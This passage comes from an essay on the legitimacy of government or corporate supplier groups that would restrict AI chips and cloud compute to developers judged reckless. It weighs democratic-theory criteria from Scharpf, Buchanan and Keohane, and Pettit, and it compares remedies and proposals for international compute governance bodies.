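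A group of governments does better on participation, at least for voters in the member countries. Dutch, Japanese and American voters can remove the governments that made the 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines, although its secret terms make it harder to judge. Voters elsewhere have no such power, even if the rules affect them. The managers of a cloud company answer to its shareholders and must obey the law, but nobody elects them. Scharpf notes that private associations can run themselves democratically, but that their power over members depends on voluntary compliance or the state's backing. Cloud companies would be setting rules for customers who had not joined their group.

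Either kind of group could produce results that are good for some people but not for others. Scharpf gives the example of Germany's central bank, which set interest rates for Germany and could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for its policy. A chip rule that suits Americans could similarly leave Kenya short of compute. Companies have customers in many countries, so they might consider more countries' interests, but they also have to make money from those customers.

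### Three criteria and a duty to explain

Buchanan and Keohane considered three simple standards of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and found each inadequate. Requiring the consent of every state would let tyrannies withhold legitimacy from a valuable institution. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak country may join only because staying out would hurt it too much. The third standard, worldwide democracy, can't be met now and isn't likely to be soon.

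They propose three criteria instead:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution doesn't persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides something people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more fully it meets these criteria. It should normally also have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights.

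Outsiders can rarely check all this for themselves, so Buchanan and Keohane also require officials to publicly justify their most controversial decisions. Critics must be able to challenge the institution's goals and the choice of people it answers to. Accountability to the wrong people doesn't make an institution legitimate. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable mainly to its biggest donors. A supplier group that reported carefully, but only to its own members, would have the same fault.

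If officials keep refusing to release information, outsiders may presume the worst. Buchanan and Keohane compare the outsiders to someone buying a used car from a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect it.

By these standards, the 2023 understanding has the consent of three democracies but does badly on openness. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is more open because it publishes its guidelines, though not its refusals. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2015) notes that scholars have raised similar concerns about private and mixed public-private bodies. The three cloud companies would start without any state's consent, and their integrity would be in doubt whenever they judged a competitor. But they have fewer diplomatic secrets than governments and could publish the whole audit standard on the first day.

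### Unchecked power

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) starts from freedom. It holds that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices without their permission or control, even without using that power. People under a kind despot may get everything they want, but they depend on the despot staying kind.

Pettit extends this to whole peoples. Another state can dominate a people, and so can a multinational company that threatens to leave unless the government cuts its taxes, or an international agency that threatens to withhold aid.

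*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how two Anthropic models became unavailable worldwide in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to them. Customers later regained access, but on Pettit's account they still depend on Washington's goodwill, as they did before the shutdown, because the government could restrict access again.

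Pettit offers two rough tests for domination. A government passes the tough-luck test if citizens who lose out from its decisions can reasonably see this as bad luck, with no reason to suspect a hostile or biased will behind it. Relations between peoples pass the straight-talk test if their representatives can speak frankly, without one side having to beg and the other giving orders. A minister whose country needs American licences for a 100,000-chip data centre has an obvious reason to speak carefully to American officials.

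A developer that failed the cloud companies' audit would have good reason to suspect bias if Google's staff had marked the audit. An independent auditor and a published test would make the failure look more like tough luck than bias. But this wouldn't fully satisfy Pettit if the companies could rewrite the test a month later, because he thinks the people under a power must help set its terms.

| Standard | Group of governments | Group of companies |
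|---|---|---|
| Participation (Scharpf) | Voters at home have a say; foreigners don't | No voters have a direct say |
| Results (Scharpf) | Can serve the public, but mainly its own | Can reduce accidents in many countries, but has to make money |
| Criteria and openness (Buchanan and Keohane) | Better on consent, worse if it keeps its terms secret | Worse on consent, and suspect when it judges competitors |
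| Unchecked power (Pettit) | Very serious for foreign buyers | Depends on other suppliers and on regulators |

For an American developer, the government group is clearly more legitimate, because the developer can vote, lobby and sue. The Kenyan developer has no vote in either group, but it might prefer the companies. If the three companies were SpaceX/xAI, CoreWeave and Anthropic, with 7% of the cloud market, it would have plenty of other suppliers. If they were Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with 61%, competition authorities outside the United States could still act against them. But if the United States and its allies refused the Kenyan developer a licence, it would lose access to most of the supply, and no court has authority over all of those governments.

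### May a seller refuse?

Suppose a chemist refuses to sell poison to a customer who has been talking about killing someone. Nobody would call the refusal illegitimate, even though the chemist wasn't elected, because the chemist is only declining to help with a murder, not claiming a right to rule the customer. Suppliers can defend themselves the same way, and the defence works well for decisions that each company makes alone.

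The argument that a supplier is declining to contribute to harm works less well for a strict no-undercut rule. Amazon might refuse a developer after reading its audit report, while Microsoft reads the same report and thinks the developer is careful. Under the strict rule, Microsoft must refuse too. Microsoft can't make that argument, because it doesn't expect any harm and is enforcing Amazon's judgement. The milder rule avoids this problem because Microsoft only has to consult Amazon before it decides.

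Supporters of the strict rule could answer that one refusal achieves nothing if the next seller says yes, because the victim still dies even if the chemist's conscience is clean. This is a fair point, but it changes the aim to preventing the harm, whoever would have supplied the means. The argument then has to rest on protecting the people in danger.

Compute also differs from poison because a refused developer loses the means to do harmless work as well. Still, the Kenyan developer can't claim chips from Amazon merely because Amazon has them. Buchanan and Keohane warn against this kind of "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Similarly, TSMC's ability to stop a dangerous developer doesn't by itself make TSMC the right body to decide which developers are dangerous.

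### The people at risk

If a reckless developer's model helped someone make a dangerous virus, the victims could be anywhere, and they would have had no vote on the developer's plans. Scharpf's example of the German central bank therefore applies whether suppliers refuse to sell to a buyer or let a developer take risks with other people's lives, since either decision burdens people who had no say in it.

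Pettit's theory gives these people some support. Under it, a people can't claim the freedom to harm other peoples, or to add unilaterally to shared dangers such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. So a country that lets its developers endanger everyone else can't claim to be dominated merely because others try to stop them.

This is the best moral argument for a joint condition, since it explains why suppliers would need to act together. It doesn't settle who should judge the danger. The possible victims didn't appoint the cloud companies to protect them, and many would like their own countries to have more AI. A villager in Kenya might want both protection from a reckless developer in California and cheap compute for a Kenyan hospital. A supplier group that claims to speak for people at risk should have a way to find out what they want.

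### Waiting for everyone

A supplier group could avoid many of these objections by waiting for a treaty that every country accepts, but the wait might be very long. In Scharpf's terms, consensus does very well on participation, because people who have agreed to a rule can hardly complain about it. It is weaker on results, because the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution. This has happened even in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has only 48 members.

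In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article, Trager (2026) sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development.

If the danger is urgent, a few suppliers have a reason to act first. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution with serious faults may still be legitimate if the alternatives are grim and it is able and willing to correct itself, so they would allow the suppliers some leeway. By the same argument, the suppliers' temporary group loses much of its claim to obedience once a better institution becomes feasible.

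### When the rule also pays

Suppliers can gain from a safety rule in ways that have nothing to do with safety. A cloud company might use one to weaken a competitor, a government might use one to keep a rival country short of chips, and both might cite security to hide embarrassing decisions.

A rule can be legitimate even if self-interest is part of the motive for it. An airline that maintains its planes partly to avoid lawsuits still has safer planes. A more useful test is whether the group follows safety or self-interest when the two would lead to different decisions. Buchanan and Keohane's integrity criterion is similar. They cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the IMF enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons.

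Each of the three defences can be checked in this way.

| Defence | Who else might gain? | What would count in the group's favour? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to contribute to harm | Google, if the refused developer competes with Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind has to pass the same audit |
| Protecting people at risk | A government that wants to slow a rival country | Careful buyers in the rival country get chips, and reckless developers at home don't |
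| Not waiting for everyone | Members who enjoy being in charge | The group has set a date for giving up its power |

A failed check most weakens the defence based on refusing to contribute to harm. If Google DeepMind doesn't have to take the audit, Google may be contributing to the same kind of harm it cites when it turns others away. The argument about people at risk is weakened less. A rule that a government adopted to hold back a rival might still protect someone in Peru, but only from the rival's developers. The argument against waiting is weaker if the group profits from its temporary position, because it then has little reason to help create its replacement.

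Secrecy is harder to judge because it can have a good reason, as it probably did in the 2023 understanding. Buchanan and Keohane mention evidence that negotiators take tougher positions when the public is watching, which makes talks more likely to fail. They still favour a very strong presumption of openness. A supplier group could reasonably negotiate in private and then publish the rules it agrees on. It could also withhold a few technical details that would help buyers cheat, as long as an outside inspector saw them.

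### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies would improve how a group makes and applies its decisions without giving outsiders a vote. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this "throughput", a third source of legitimacy between Scharpf's inputs and outputs. It includes efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation.

| Remedy | What it could fix | What it costs |
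|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Buyers don't know how to qualify | Some buyers learn to pass without being careful |
| Reasons for each refusal | Buyers can't correct mistakes or spot bias | The group may have to reveal intelligence or technical secrets |
| Independent appeal | Careful buyers lose access by mistake | Delay, and some reckless buyers get through |
| Seats for buyers | Buyers have no say in the rules | Buyers may vote for an easy test |
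| Open membership | Members shut out rival suppliers | More members to monitor, and slower decisions |
| Guaranteed supply | Buyers comply and are still refused | Members give up bargaining power |
| Outside inspectors | Members judge their own competitors | Money, and a risk of leaks |
| Expiry date | Emergency powers become permanent | Rules may lapse while the danger remains |
| Transfer to a public body | A few companies or governments rule everyone else | Years of negotiation, and political pressure |

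Published criteria and written reasons are the easiest remedies to adopt, and the others depend on them. An appeal, for example, requires criteria for the panel to apply and reasons for the buyer to contest.

Appeals would help careful customers but also let some reckless ones get chips. In the earlier example of a strict no-undercut rule, the first supplier refuses one in ten careful customers and nine in ten reckless ones. Suppose every refused customer appeals, and the panel reverses 80% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the correct ones. The share of careful customers without chips would fall from 10% to 2%, while the share of reckless customers with chips would rise from 10% to 19%. If 100 careful customers and 10 reckless ones applied, appeals would get chips to eight more careful customers and about one more reckless one. Most people would accept that if the reckless customer might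 cause a data leak, but not if it might cause a pandemic.

Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Security Council's sanctions blacklists as an example of global rules that can harm individuals. In 2009, the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its Al-Qaida list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member takes the case to the full Council. A supplier group could make its appeal panel's decisions equally hard to block. The panel could release Microsoft from its promise not to sell without having to force Amazon to sell.

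Giving buyers seats would address participation more directly. On a board of three suppliers, three buyers and three independent experts, neither side of the market could decide alone. But the buyers' seats would probably go to large developers, not to the small one in Kenya. Majority votes also work best among people who feel they belong together. Scharpf argues that a minority needs reason to trust that the majority cares about its welfare. Competing developers in countries that distrust one another may not have that reason.

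Open membership helps rival suppliers. If any company that applies the audit honestly can join, the three founders can't use the group's label to hold back a smaller cloud company. But open membership doesn't help refused customers, who may have even fewer suppliers to buy from as the group grows.

For a buyer that fears domination, guaranteed supply matters more. The IAEA has offered a small version of this since 2019 by keeping a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, roughly enough for one large reactor, for countries that meet their safeguards obligations but can't get fuel from their usual suppliers. Stored chips would soon be out of date, so an AI version would have to reserve capacity in working data centres. At the price used earlier, keeping 10,000 chips ready for each of three customers would cost about $120 million a month if the chips sat idle. The group could recover much of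 this by renting out the chips to customers who agreed to give them up at short notice.

An expiry date would force members to justify the rules again and to review technical limits that are going out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for an expert panel to revise compute limits regularly, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Its plan would stop the largest training runs instead of vetting buyers, but an audit threshold of 10,000 chips would become outdated for the same reason.

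### Certifying countries

Several proposals would put an international body in charge of the rules from the start. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed one, for an International AI Organization. It would certify countries instead of companies, much as existing bodies check national rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering.

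The organisation would set minimum standards and, as in Belfield's plan, check the national regulators who applied them. Certified countries could refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified ones. They could also ban imports of any goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. Later, the organisation could make enforcing these bans a condition of keeping a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually requires governments to cooperate, but this scheme would make punishment the default unless they cooperated to prevent it.

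The plan includes several of the remedies above. The board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and members from countries with and without leading AI developers. Countries without enough inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, so poverty would be less of an obstacle to certification. Local regulators would deal with the developers, which should make it harder for foreign governments to use inspections to steal technology. Trager and colleagues also want the organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI and its benefits.

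The trade bans weaken the plan's claim to have its members' consent. A country that would lose both its chips and many of its export customers has little choice about joining. For this reason, Buchanan and Keohane discount weak countries' consent to WTO membership. Board seats would partly make up for the lack of choice, because countries that joined under pressure could at least help to change the rules.

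Trager and colleagues accept that the scheme may have to start with a few countries and expand later. The founders would write the first standards without most of the people who would have to follow them, as the nuclear suppliers did in 1975. Later members' consent would be more meaningful if the founders promised to reopen the standards once more countries had joined.

### Other public bodies

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set the safeguards for the Secure Chips Agreement. It would also promote research, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits, which buyers should like better than the safeguards. It would start by testing leading models and building on the existing network of government AI safety institutes. Checks on compliance and trial inspections of data centres would come later. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build.

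*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a consortium that would begin by collecting information. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, would help found it, but any country could join and all members would govern it together. Owners of large computing clusters in member countries would report where the clusters are, who uses them and for what. The consortium would publish a yearly report on the world's compute and study whether its unequal distribution is holding back poorer regions.

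Starting with a register would help legitimacy, because countries could see who controls compute before anyone wrote rules about refusing to supply it. But a register alone would not stop a reckless developer.

Political interest in such bodies grew in the autumn of 2026. In September, the leaders of Norway and Finland called for independent audits, mandatory testing and joint reporting of serious incidents (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). They want UN members to work towards an institution that sets standards, helps with verification and convenes countries when AI reaches certain levels of ability. Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA, and the prime minister's office said that gaps in countries' access to the benefits of AI must not widen. The same month, Robinson and Üzümcü called for AI to be governed like other global risks,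 from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026).

In December, Trager proposed a new standards organisation for AI modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Such a body could start much sooner than a treaty organisation, but countries could have to choose whether to follow AI standards set by a group they don't belong to. Many countries already follow the banking standards of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, without being members.

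The United States might choose a mixed model at home. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the AI industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and disciplines them. A federal agency supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals. The cloud companies' audit could work the same way. American customers would gain a good deal of protection, but the Kenyan developer would still follow rules that only Americans could change.

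An international body wouldn't remove the suppliers' underlying power either. According to E-IR, a website on international relations, Pettit thinks that states can control international agencies quite well, but that the agencies can't restrain a state whose power comes from its wealth or strategic position. If an agency certified Kenya, the United States could still refuse to license the chips. Kenya would need a binding promise from the supplier governments to sell to any certified country, even one they disliked.
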